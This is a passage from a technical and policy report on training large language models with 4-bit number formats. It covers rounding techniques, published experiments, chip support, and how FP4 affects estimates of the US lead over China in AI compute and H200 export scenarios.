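Applying it to the second block in the earlier example (0.4, −0.7, 24, 1.1) gives 12.4, 12.0, −12.7 and −10.9. The largest magnitude falls from 24 to 12.7, so the scale can be about half as large.

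The transform does not change the result of the multiplication, apart from rounding. If *H* is the matrix, *H* times its transpose leaves numbers unchanged. Software can therefore transform both inputs, and the two transforms cancel:

(*AH*)(*H*ᵀ*B*) = *AB*

Transforming only four numbers at a time doesn't preserve the small values in this block, because the four transformed numbers differ by less than the rounding step at that size and all round to the same magnitude. A transform over 16 numbers cuts a lone outlier to about a quarter of its size. In a 12-billion-weight model, Abecassis and colleagues found that groups of 4 gave worse results than groups of 16, while groups of 128 were only slightly better than groups of 16.

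"Random" refers to randomly flipping the signs of some numbers before the transform. Without this step, the transform can create an outlier, as when it turns the block 12, 12, 12, 12 into 24, 0, 0, 0. If the last 12 is first changed to −12, every transformed number has a magnitude of 12. Random signs make it unlikely that a regular pattern in the data will line up with the matrix.

Stochastic rounding adds more noise when the scale is large. The transform limits this noise by spreading the outliers, as Tseng, Yu and Park (2025) show in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports the same effect with NVFP4.

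Researchers disagree about how much randomness training needs. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), training with MXFP4 in all three multiplications failed with stochastic rounding alone but succeeded with a Hadamard transform that had no random signs. Abecassis and colleagues found that random signs made no difference in a small model but helped in a larger one trained for longer, so the advantage may appear only at scale.

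Most methods transform the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication, and some also transform the inputs to the multiplication that computes *dX*. In a small test by Abecassis and colleagues, using the transform in the forward pass made results worse, probably because the transform added more rounding error than it removed.

#### Keeping some layers in higher precision

Some layers do not work well in 4 bits even with these techniques. Abecassis and colleagues found that training failed when every linear layer used NVFP4, mainly because of the last few layers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* traces this to outliers that grow from layer to layer and are largest near the end of the model. The usual remedy is to keep about 15 percent of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end. Agrusa and colleagues found that their improved method still needed these BF16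 layers.

Keeping some of the arithmetic in BF16 is a simple remedy, but it loses a lot of speed. Suppose a chip is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and 15 percent of the arithmetic stays in BF16. If doing all of it in BF16 would take 1 unit of time, the BF16 part takes 0.15 units and the FP4 part takes 0.85 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.21. The BF16 part therefore uses about 41 percent of the total time, and the overall speedup is 2.8 times instead of four.

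The other techniques also take time. Hu notes that calculating scales, converting numbers and rearranging them in memory can cancel out the gain from faster multiplication. Good software combines these steps so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

### Three uses of 4-bit numbers

News reports and model descriptions often use "4-bit" for three different practices. Only 4-bit training makes the multiplications in training faster.

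| Practice | What has 4 bits | How the chip multiplies | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit training | Weights, activations and gradients that enter the multiplications | In 4 bits | Faster training |
| Quantization-aware training | Weights, rounded to 4 bits and converted back | In 8 or 16 bits | A model that works well with 4-bit weights later |
| 4-bit storage | Weights in memory, and sometimes activations | In 8 or 16 bits | Less memory and less data to move |

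The 4-bit training method described above needs a chip with native support for FP4, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Researchers often test it on chips without such support by rounding the numbers to 4 bits, converting them back and multiplying in BF16. Wang and colleagues did this on AMD chips, and Taghian and colleagues did it on Huawei chips. These simulations can show how 4-bit rounding affects a model's quality, but not how it affects speed.

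Quantization-aware training prepares a model for 4-bit weights. DeepSeek used it for its V4 models after the main training run (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The software rounds the 32-bit master weights to MXFP4, converts them to FP8 and multiplies in FP8. Because the 4-bit rounding errors are present during training, the model can adapt to them.

Converting from FP4 to FP8 loses nothing as long as the scales of the small 4-bit blocks do not differ too much. E4M3 includes every E2M1 value and has enough extra range to absorb those scales. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its existing FP8 training software, but the multiplications in this stage ran no faster than before.

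DeepSeek made one indirect gain during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. It used the actual 4-bit weights to write the answers, which reduced the amount of data the chips had to read from memory.

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits saves memory, even without using a chip's 4-bit circuits. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss stores most of its weights in MXFP4, but Luo and colleagues point out that its activations have more bits, so the chip's 4-bit computing power goes unused. DeepSeek's V4 models multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations when they run. On current chips, the peak speed is the same as for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, though DeepSeek thinks future chips could do it a third more efficiently.

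Storing numbers in low precision can also help during training. Taghian and colleagues cite a method for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which have no FP4 circuits, that stores activations and sends them between chips in FP4 but calculates in FP8. A developer may therefore have produced a model with 4-bit weights in any of these ways, or by training it entirely in 16 bits and rounding the weights afterward.

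## Does 4-bit training work for large models, and who uses it?

Training with 4-bit numbers works for models with hundreds of billions of weights, with a small loss of accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest documented case, an Nvidia model with 550 billion weights. Nvidia appears to be the only developer that has documented using 4-bit arithmetic for the main training run of a large released model. DeepSeek and Moonshot used 4-bit numbers only in later stages, to make the finished models cheaper to run. In a test on an 8-billion-weight model, 4-bit training was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as 16-bit training, although the chips' peak speed is at least four times as high with 4-bit numbers.

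### From 16 bits to 8

Nvidia's H100 could calculate in FP8 from late 2022, but developers were slow to adopt FP8 for training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the early methods were too unstable to save money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8 in 2024, using custom software that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes. *To FP8 and Back Again* cites DeepSeek's need to write its own software as evidence that the earlier methods did not work well. Most of the notable models still used 16-bit formats in 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

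Research on precision scaling laws suggested that developers should not go much below FP8. These laws predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the number of bits. With fewer bits, a developer can use a larger model or more data with the same computing power, but each weight holds less information. IFP reports that research from about 2024 put the best balance at 7 to 8 bits.

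That balance depends on the method as well as the number of bits. Agrusa and colleagues describe a 2025 method called Quartet, which separates the damage from 4-bit rounding into two parts. Rounding errors in the forward pass act like a cut in model size, and biased gradients act like a cut in training data. NVFP4's small blocks reduce the first, and stochastic rounding reduces the second. The best precision may therefore be lower than the 2024 research suggested. Nvidia's first large NVFP4 study showed that 4-bit training was possible, but not that 4 bits was the best choice, because it left new scaling laws to future work.

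### The main experiments

Researchers usually test 4-bit training by training the same model both in 4-bit and at higher precision, then comparing the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The table shows how much higher the loss was with 4-bit training.

| Study | Weights | Training tokens | 4-bit format | Baseline | Extra loss | 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | about 1.5% | unclear |
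| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% and 0.81% | unclear |
| Taghian and colleagues | 1, 8 and 30 billion | 50 billion | HiF4 | BF16 | 1.25%, 0.85% and 0.88% | emulated |
| Hu | 8 billion | up to 160 billion | NVFP4 and MXFP4 | BF16 | 0.87% to 2.11% | native |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | short BF16 runs | under 0.4% | native |

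The 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* stayed within 1 percent of the same model trained in FP8 for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5 percent at the end, when Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In a separate test, switching to BF16 for this last phase removed much of the gap. The gap to a model trained entirely in BF16 could be larger, because FP8 may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

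The extra loss had little effect on most test scores:

| Tests | FP8 score | NVFP4 score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Coding | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

Coding is the exception. Nvidia suspects the difference is noise, since one of the two coding scores dropped only at the final measurement. That is plausible, because the 4-bit model scored about 3 points higher on some other individual tests.

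Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Agrusa and colleagues improved on Nvidia's 2025 method by 0.24 percentage points for an 8-billion-weight model and 0.36 for a 30-billion-weight one. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* reports that the gap fell from 0.94 to 0.59 percent in tests on models of up to 7 billion weights.

Huawei's results look as good as Nvidia's, but they come from much shorter runs. Taghian and colleagues simulated the 4-bit rounding on a cluster of 512 Ascend 910B chips, so they could measure accuracy but not speed. With HiF4, average accuracy on seven tests fell by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. The drop was slightly smaller than with NVFP4 on all three models, but the difference was at most 0.14 points, which the researchers consider too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

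The Huawei study's more important claim is that HiF4 needs fewer remedies. It trained stably with only a Hadamard transform and with nearly every linear layer in 4 bits. Nvidia's experience suggests that 50 billion tokens is too few to test this. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then failed. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. HiF4 may avoid the late failure because it covers a wider range of values, but Huawei has not published a run long enough to show whether it does.

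### The 550-billion-weight run

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with native NVFP4 arithmetic in all three multiplications of a training step. The model is a mixture of experts that uses 55 billion of its weights for each token. Each of those weights takes part in about six operations per token during training, so the run took roughly:

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The same formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Nvidia's 4-bit run therefore used about two thirds as much computation as the main training run of a leading Chinese model.

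Training a second full model in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the 4-bit model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16, and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the BF16 copies.

This probably understates how much 4-bit training degrades the model, because the branches were short and started from weights that 4-bit training had produced. In the first two, the gap was still growing slowly, from 0.27 to 0.33 percent and from 0.28 to 0.34 percent. In the third, it shrank to 0.03 percent, but training had started to fail in both precisions by then, so this is not evidence that the 4-bit model had caught up.

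Training failed twice. The first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia was adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 to save communication time. Nvidia fixed it by returning to an earlier copy of the model and restoring the 32-bit sums. It never found the cause of the second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens, but avoided a repeat by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early. It also cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens.

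Switching to BF16 did not prevent the second failure, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. But 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training could have left the model in an unstable state that higher precision could no longer fix. Some internal values began rising abnormally after about 7.5 trillion tokens, long before the branch started.

The finished base model scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2's base model and 69.2 for Kimi K2's. These scores show that a model trained in 4-bit precision can perform well, but they don't show how much the precision affected the result, because the models also differ in data and design.

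### How much faster is it?

Nvidia's 12-billion-weight study focused on accuracy and did not measure training speed. Hu measured both accuracy and speed on Blackwell chips, using an 8-billion-weight model with the design of Meta's Llama 3. The two NVFP4 rows in the table show results from Nvidia's standard training library, Transformer Engine, and the MXFP4 row shows results from Hu's own software.

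| Method | Tokens per second per chip | Speed relative to BF16 | Extra loss | Speed at equal loss (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | none | 1 |
| NVFP4 | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 0.97 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.10 |
| MXFP4 | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.03 |

Hu's fastest method reached 37,900 tokens per second, twice the BF16 speed. In theory, 4-bit multiplication is four times as fast as BF16 on a GB200 and six times as fast on a GB300. Much of the gap between the theoretical and measured speedups comes from the time spent preparing numbers for multiplication. Hu's software reduces this overhead, which makes it over a third faster than the standard library. Even so, the MXFP4 run performed only 86 percent as many operations per second as the chip's BF16 peak, or at most about a fifth of its 4-bit peak.

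The last column estimates how much speed remains if the developer trains for longer to make up for the extra loss. It relies on an 8-billion-weight comparison in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. There, MXFP4 ended about 1 percentage point further above BF16 than NVFP4 did, and it needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up. If each point of extra loss costs 36 percent more tokens, a method with *g* points of extra loss has an effective speed of:

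measured speed ÷ 1.36^*g*

By this estimate, almost all of the gain disappears. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Hu's runs were much shorter than Nvidia's, and extra tokens reduce the loss faster early in training. Hu also found that the methods with the lowest loss did not always do best on other tests. On the other hand, the baseline is BF16, so a developer who already trains in FP8 would gain less by moving to 4 bits.

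Accuracy therefore matters as much as speed in deciding whether 4-bit training is worthwhile. If the accuracy gap for a large model is only a few tenths of a percent, as the Nemotron 3 Ultra branches suggest, the developer keeps most of the speed gain. Nvidia has the data to settle this, but its account of the model's main training run doesn't compare its speed with FP8 or BF16.

### Which chips can calculate in 4 bits?

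| Chips | Native 4-bit arithmetic | Peak 4-bit speed relative to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H20 | No | |
| Nvidia B200 and GB200 | Yes | 2 times |
| Nvidia B300 and GB300 | Yes | 3 times |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | No | |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Rated for it, but unproven in training | 2 times |
| Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium | No, as of December 2025 | |

The entry for TPUs and Trainium comes from IFP, which gave it as the reason Google and Anthropic were not training in 4 bits. It may not apply to chips Google and Amazon have released since. Anthropic has also begun renting Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

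The evidence conflicts on whether the Ascend 950 has 4-bit circuits. Its rated 4-bit speed is 2 petaFLOP/s, twice its 8-bit speed, which implies that it does. But Taghian and colleagues, who work at Huawei, write that no Ascend chip runs HiF4 or MXFP4 natively yet. They may have written this before they could use the 950, since they ran their experiments on the older 910B. Until Huawei publishes a native 4-bit training run, the 950's rating is weak evidence that developers can train in 4-bit on the chip.

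### What recent models used

| Model | Developer | Use of low-precision numbers | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | FP8 multiplications | 8-bit training |
| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI | MXFP4 weights, activations with more bits | 4-bit storage |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra (2026) | Nvidia | NVFP4 multiplications in most layers | 4-bit training |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | DeepSeek | MXFP4 expert weights, FP8 multiplications | Preparation for 4-bit use |
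| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | MXFP4 weights, 8-bit activations | Preparation for 4-bit use |

Even the two Nemotron models are not entirely 4-bit. In Ultra, Nvidia kept higher precision for the last 16 of 108 layers and for several sensitive parts throughout the model, including the attention projections.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's V4 models multiply in FP4 only in the indexer, a small component that picks which parts of a long text the model should attend to. A lack of hardware probably isn't why DeepSeek waited until after the main training run to use 4-bit numbers, since Unemployment Labs found traces in V4's weights that point to Blackwell chips.

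The summary page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and quantization-aware training. Moonshot started the quantization-aware training only at the supervised fine-tuning stage, after the main training run, so the 4-bit weights don't show that it used 4-bit arithmetic for most of the model's training.

Developers with older chips can still use 4-bit storage during training to save memory and communication time, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues do in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). This could suit Chinese developers, who have many Hopper chips.

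The benefit of 4-bit numbers is clearer when a finished model serves users. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that an NVFP4 version of the Super model handled 2.43 times as much work as the BF16 version in a test of interactive agents. Across 36 benchmarks, the NVFP4 version's median score was 99.6 percent of the BF16 version's. Nvidia made the 4-bit version after training, with an extra stage that helped recover accuracy.

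### Do the leading US laboratories train in 4 bits?

In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that any frontier developer was using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic to speed up training. It based this partly on conversations with industry experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss was no exception, because its training mixed 4-bit numbers with higher precision.

The finding no longer holds for the whole industry. Six months later, Nvidia reported using 4-bit arithmetic for most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's linear layers, at a scale close to that of leading Chinese models. The finding may still hold for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. None of them has disclosed using 4-bit arithmetic in the main training run of a flagship model, but they publish so little about their methods that their silence is weak evidence.

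Past changes in number format took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI data that IFP cites. Blackwell chips became widely available in 2025, so at the same pace 4-bit training would become common in 2028 or 2029. It could happen sooner, because Nvidia has published a working method and the software to run it. The companies with the largest training budgets also have the most to save.

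## How much does the choice of precision change the US-China comparison?

The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 have about 26 times the computing power of the chips Huawei makes in FP8, and would have about 41 times as much in FP4. Nvidia's B300 triples its speed when it switches from 8 to 4 bits, while Huawei's Ascend 950 only doubles its speed and the older Ascend 910C gains nothing. The practical effect is smaller, because some work stays in higher precision and many US chips cannot calculate in FP4. Across the two countries' total production, moving from FP8 to FP4 probably increases the US lead by about a quarter.

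### Chip against chip

The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOP/s for ordinary "dense" calculations. The Blackwell figures come from Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip servers, and the Rubin figures from those for its 72-chip rack.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Gain from FP8 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | no support | none |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2 times |
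| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3 times |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2 times |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.75 | no support | no support | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

The lead in each format is one chip's speed divided by the other's. If a chip doesn't support a format, the calculation uses the fastest format it supports.

| Comparison | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
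| B300 over H200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| B300 over Ascend 950 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| B300 over Ascend 910C | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Rubin over Ascend 950 | 7.3 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Epoch AI's view that the format seldom matters holds for the B200 and the Ascend 950. Both chips are twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so the B200 leads by 4.5 times in either format. The B300 is an exception because, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, it is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8 or BF16.

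Rubin returns to a doubling of speed from FP8 to FP4. Its advertised FP4 speed of 50 petaFLOP/s is almost three times its FP8 speed, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* confirms that this figure is for sparse calculations. Comparing it with the Ascend 950's dense 2 petaFLOP/s would overstate Rubin's lead as 25 times instead of 17.5. Rubin's unusual jump is from BF16 to FP8, where it becomes 4.4 times as fast. A developer who still trains in 16 bits therefore gets much less out of Rubin than its H100e rating implies.

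Even the choice between two 8-bit formats can matter. The B300 performs fewer than 0.4 quadrillion operations per second with 8-bit integers (INT8), while Huawei's Ascend 950 runs INT8 about as fast as FP8. Huawei's chip is therefore much faster at INT8, though this matters little to developers who use FP8.

Product announcements sometimes give a chip's speed in one format and compare it with a rival's in another. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports that Huawei's card reaches 1.56 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and that Huawei claims this is 2.87 times the speed of Nvidia's H20. That ratio matches the cards' 16-bit speeds, which are 0.425 petaFLOP/s for the Atlas 350 and 0.148 for the H20. The H20 has no FP4 circuits, but the Atlas 350 in FP4 is 5.3 times as fast as the H20 in FP8.

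### Is the Ascend 950's 4-bit speed real?

The speeds of 1 and 2 petaFLOP/s come from Huawei's roadmap, which Xu presented in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Some products Huawei now sells are slower. Its specifications for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs work out to 0.92 petaFLOP/s per chip in FP8 and 1.78 in FP4, and those for an eight-chip server work out to 0.80 and 1.56.

According to Lockwood's reference page on Ascend chips, Huawei's technical white paper lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 active cores, and only the 36-core version reaches the roadmap speeds. The B300 is 5.6 times as fast as the slowest version in FP8 and 8.6 times as fast in FP4. The slower versions widen the gap by about the same proportion in both formats, so they hardly change the effect of precision.

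The white paper also suggests that the chip has 4-bit circuits, which a paper by Huawei's own researchers had left in doubt. According to Lockwood, the white paper lists the matrix units as four times as fast in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in 16-bit.

It is less certain that developers can train in 4 bits on the Ascend 950. Huawei advertises MXFP4 for inference on its server page. HiF4, the 4-bit format that did well in Huawei's short training experiments, arrives only with the Ascend 960, according to Xu. 4-bit training on the 950 would therefore have to use MXFP4, which rounds less accurately. If 4-bit training worked on the B300 but developers had to stay in FP8 on the 950, the B300's lead would be 13.5 times, twice its lead when both use FP4. Software and training methods could therefore matter more for training than whether the gain is twofold or threefold.

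### When only part of the work moves to FP4

A real training run never gets the full gain, because some of the work stays in higher precision. Let *f* be the share of the FP8 running time that moves to FP4, and *s* the chip's gain in FP4. The overall speedup is:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If *f* is 0.8, a job that took 100 hours in FP8 has 20 hours of unchanged work. On a B300, the other 80 hours shrink to about 27, so the job takes 47 hours and the speedup is 2.1 times. On an Ascend 950, the 80 hours shrink to 40, so the speedup is 1.7 times. The B300's lead grows from 4.5 to about 5.8 times.

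| Share moved to FP4 | B300 speedup | Ascend 950 speedup | B300's lead over Ascend 950 | B300's lead over H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6.75 | 6.8 |

The choice of format matters much more in the comparison with the H200, which does not speed up at all.

Measured speeds suggest that *f* is well below 0.8 with current software. In Hu's test on Blackwell chips, 4-bit training was about twice as fast as BF16, although the chips' peak speed is four to six times as high in 4-bit. By the formula, the multiplications done in 4-bit would take up only about 60 to 65 percent of the running time in BF16. They would already take half as long in FP8, so for a developer starting from FP8, *f* would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The B300's lead over the Ascend 950 would then be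 about 5 times, barely more than in FP8. Better software could raise both *f* and the lead.

The table also assumes that *f* is the same on both chips, but it is probably lower on the B300. In FP8, the B300 can do about 560 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 250 for the 950DT. It finishes its multiplications sooner relative to the rest of the work, so they take up a smaller share of its time. If that share were 0.8 on the 950DT and 0.6 on the B300, FP4 would make both chips 1.7 times as fast and leave the gap unchanged.

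### The 2026 production totals

Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 0.88 million for Huawei, which gives the lead of 26 times. The FP4 totals below are a calculation from those estimates, not figures that Epoch AI has published. They still use the H100's FP8 speed as the unit:

1. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s count as 540,000 H100e in FP8. In FP4 they double to 1.08 million.
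2. Its 430,000 Ascend 910Cs stay at 327,000 H100e, so Huawei's total rises to about 1.41 million.
3. Nvidia's total would be 46 million if every chip doubled its speed in FP4, and 69 million if every chip tripled it.
4. Dividing these by 1.41 million gives a lead of between 33 and 49 times.

Where the answer falls in this range depends on how many B300s and Rubins Nvidia makes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to consist mainly of these two generations. It estimates 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e, an average of 3.9 H100e per chip. A chip in a GB300 system counts as 2.53 H100e and a Rubin as 8.8, so if Nvidia made only these two, about 1.3 million would be Rubins. They would be about a fifth of the chips but half of the FP8 compute. If half the compute doubles and half triples, Nvidia's total rises to about 58 million H100e and its lead to 41 times.

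These figures favor the 910C because Epoch AI's rating of 0.76 H100e compares 16-bit speeds. A 910C running in 16 bits is only 0.38 times as fast as an H100 running in FP8. The last column of the table corrects for this.

| Format | Nvidia's lead, Epoch AI's rating for the 910C | Nvidia's lead, 910C at its actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18 | 18 |
| FP8 | 26 | 33 |
| FP4 | 41 (33–49) | 46 (37–56) |

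With the correction, moving from 16 to 8 bits changes the comparison more than moving from 8 to 4. In BF16, Rubin loses most of its advantage and the 910C has no disadvantage from missing formats. In FP8, Rubin regains that advantage and the 910C is at a disadvantage because it lacks FP8. Moving to FP4 widens the gap further only because the B300 gains extra speed at 4 bits and the 910C lacks FP4.

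The effect of FP4 should also shrink as Nvidia moves to Rubin and Huawei uses up the foreign memory it needs for the 910C. If Nvidia made only Rubins and Huawei only 950s or 960s, both totals would double from FP8 to FP4, so the lead would stay the same.

Uncertainty in the production estimates could change the result by a similar amount. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output could reach 6 percent of Nvidia's, which would cut Nvidia's FP8 lead to about 17 times.

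### The Institute for Progress estimate

In December 2025, IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. This estimate covers all the major chipmakers, unlike the comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. The low figure is for FP8, and the high one assumes that developers use FP4 wherever their chips support it.

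The assumptions in the report roughly reproduce this range. IFP attributes 63 percent of US production to Nvidia and lets all of it triple in speed. It also counts 7 percent of production, about half of Google's TPU output, as able to use 4-bit integers for inference. If those TPUs double in speed and the remaining 30 percent of production gains nothing, total US compute rises by:

0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33 times

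Multiplying 21 by 2.33 gives 49. The assumed Nvidia share of 63 percent is realistic, because Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's share at 65.5 percent of the H100e that five large chipmakers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

Two of the assumptions now look wrong. The first is that Huawei's chips would gain nothing from FP4. Huawei had announced 4-bit support for the Ascend 950 three months earlier, and that chip makes up most of Huawei's 2026 production. By the calculation above, Huawei's total compute is 1.6 times as high in FP4, which lowers the upper figure from 49 to about 30. The second assumption is that all of Nvidia's chips would run three times as fast. Rubin gains less than that, so Nvidia's average speedup is about 2.5 times, and the upper figure falls further, to about 26.

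The corrected range of 21 to 26 assumes that all Chinese production sees the same gain as Huawei's. It would be somewhat wider if chips from the smaller Chinese makers lacked FP4, or if newer Google and Amazon chips supported it. Still, most of the difference between IFP's two headline figures came from assuming that only one side would benefit.

The starting figure of 21 is uncertain too, because IFP also expected Chinese output to be only 1 to 2 percent of US output in 2026, a US lead of 50 to 100 times. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, although the United States does not keep all the chips its companies produce.

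### H200 exports by number format

IFP published its report just before news broke that the US government would allow H200 exports. It modeled nine export scenarios, which differ in how much China buys and whether making H200s takes capacity from Blackwells. With unrestricted exports, the US lead fell to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in FP8 and between 2.1 and 6.7 times in FP4.

The main text labels both ranges as FP4, but the lower one must be for FP8, because FP4 speeds up the US fleet more than the Chinese one. The summary combines them into a single range of 6.7 to 1.2 times, with a low end slightly below the 1.3 in the text. In every version, unlimited H200 sales would have removed most of the US lead in new compute.

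FP4 multiplies the lead by only about 1.6 to 1.7 in these scenarios, compared with 2.3 in the scenario without exports. One reason is that IFP assumes China would also smuggle some Blackwells, and FP4 would speed those up too.

The format also changes how expensive it is to replace Blackwells with H200s. IFP assumes that servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. To match that cluster's FP8 speed, a developer needs 2.25 times as many H200s:

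- An H200 server costs 55 percent as much as a B300 server, so the server cost becomes 0.71 × 2.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.88.
- Networking costs grow with the number of chips, to 0.19 × 2.25 ≈ 0.43.
- An H200 server uses about two thirds as much power, so energy becomes 0.10 × 2.25 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15.

The H200 cluster costs 1.46 times as much as the B300 cluster, close to the 50 percent premium that IFP reports. If the B300s run in FP4, the developer needs 6.75 times as many H200s as B300s, and the same calculation gives 4.4 times the cost, compared with IFP's figure of about five times. A Chinese company, or a government willing to subsidize it, could plausibly pay the smaller premium for a large training cluster, but the larger one would be much harder to justify.

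So far, the outcome has been much closer to the scenario without exports. Nvidia's reported sales suggest that China received about 100,000 H200s before shipments stopped. Adding them to Huawei's production and subtracting them from Nvidia's lowers the FP8 lead from 26 times to about 23 times. If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the lead would fall to about 14 times in FP8 but only to about 27 times in FP4.

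### Which developers gain?

Production figures overstate what FP4 can do for US developers today, because their fleets include older chips. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025, and the Blackwells supplied 63 percent of its compute. If FP4 doubled the speed of every Blackwell, OpenAI's total compute would rise by a factor of 1.6, from 1.74 million H100e to the equivalent of 2.8 million. If FP4 tripled their speed, the total would rise by a factor of 2.3, to the equivalent of 3.9 million.

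Anthropic would gain less, because Trainium2 chips, which lack FP4, drew about half of its fleet's power by Epoch AI's estimate. If all its other chips were Nvidia's, in the same mix as OpenAI's, its fleet would speed up by at most 1.7 times. Some were Google TPUs, so the real gain would be lower. Google DeepMind relies mainly on TPUs and had even less reason to adopt FP4 for training. FP4 therefore favors the US companies that bought or rented the most recent Nvidia chips.

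At the end of 2025, almost none of the AI chips that China had made or legally imported could calculate in FP4, so Chinese developers also needed Blackwells, either smuggled or rented, to gain from it. Traces in several Chinese models suggest that their developers used these chips for training.

Suppose Blackwells made up half of the smuggled compute and half of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and ran twice as fast in FP4. The total available to Chinese developers would rise by 26 percent, from 2.85 million to 3.6 million H100e, a much smaller gain than OpenAI's. OpenAI's fleet would then go from about 60 percent of the Chinese total to between 80 and 110 percent.

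FP4 also makes access to Blackwells more important for China. In the same example, Blackwells supply 26 percent of Chinese developers' compute in FP8 but 41 percent in FP4. Losing rented Blackwells under the November 2026 rule would therefore cut their compute by a larger percentage in FP4, and they could only partly replace the chips with Ascend 950s.

### Why generating text is different

FP4 circuits make little difference when memory bandwidth limits speed, as it usually does when a model generates text. IFP points out that a Hopper chip storing the weights in 4 bits halves the data it reads for each token, just as a Blackwell chip does.

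For a model with 70 billion weights, the time needed to read them all once is:

| Chip | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8-bit weights (milliseconds) | 4-bit weights (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 43.8 | 21.9 |

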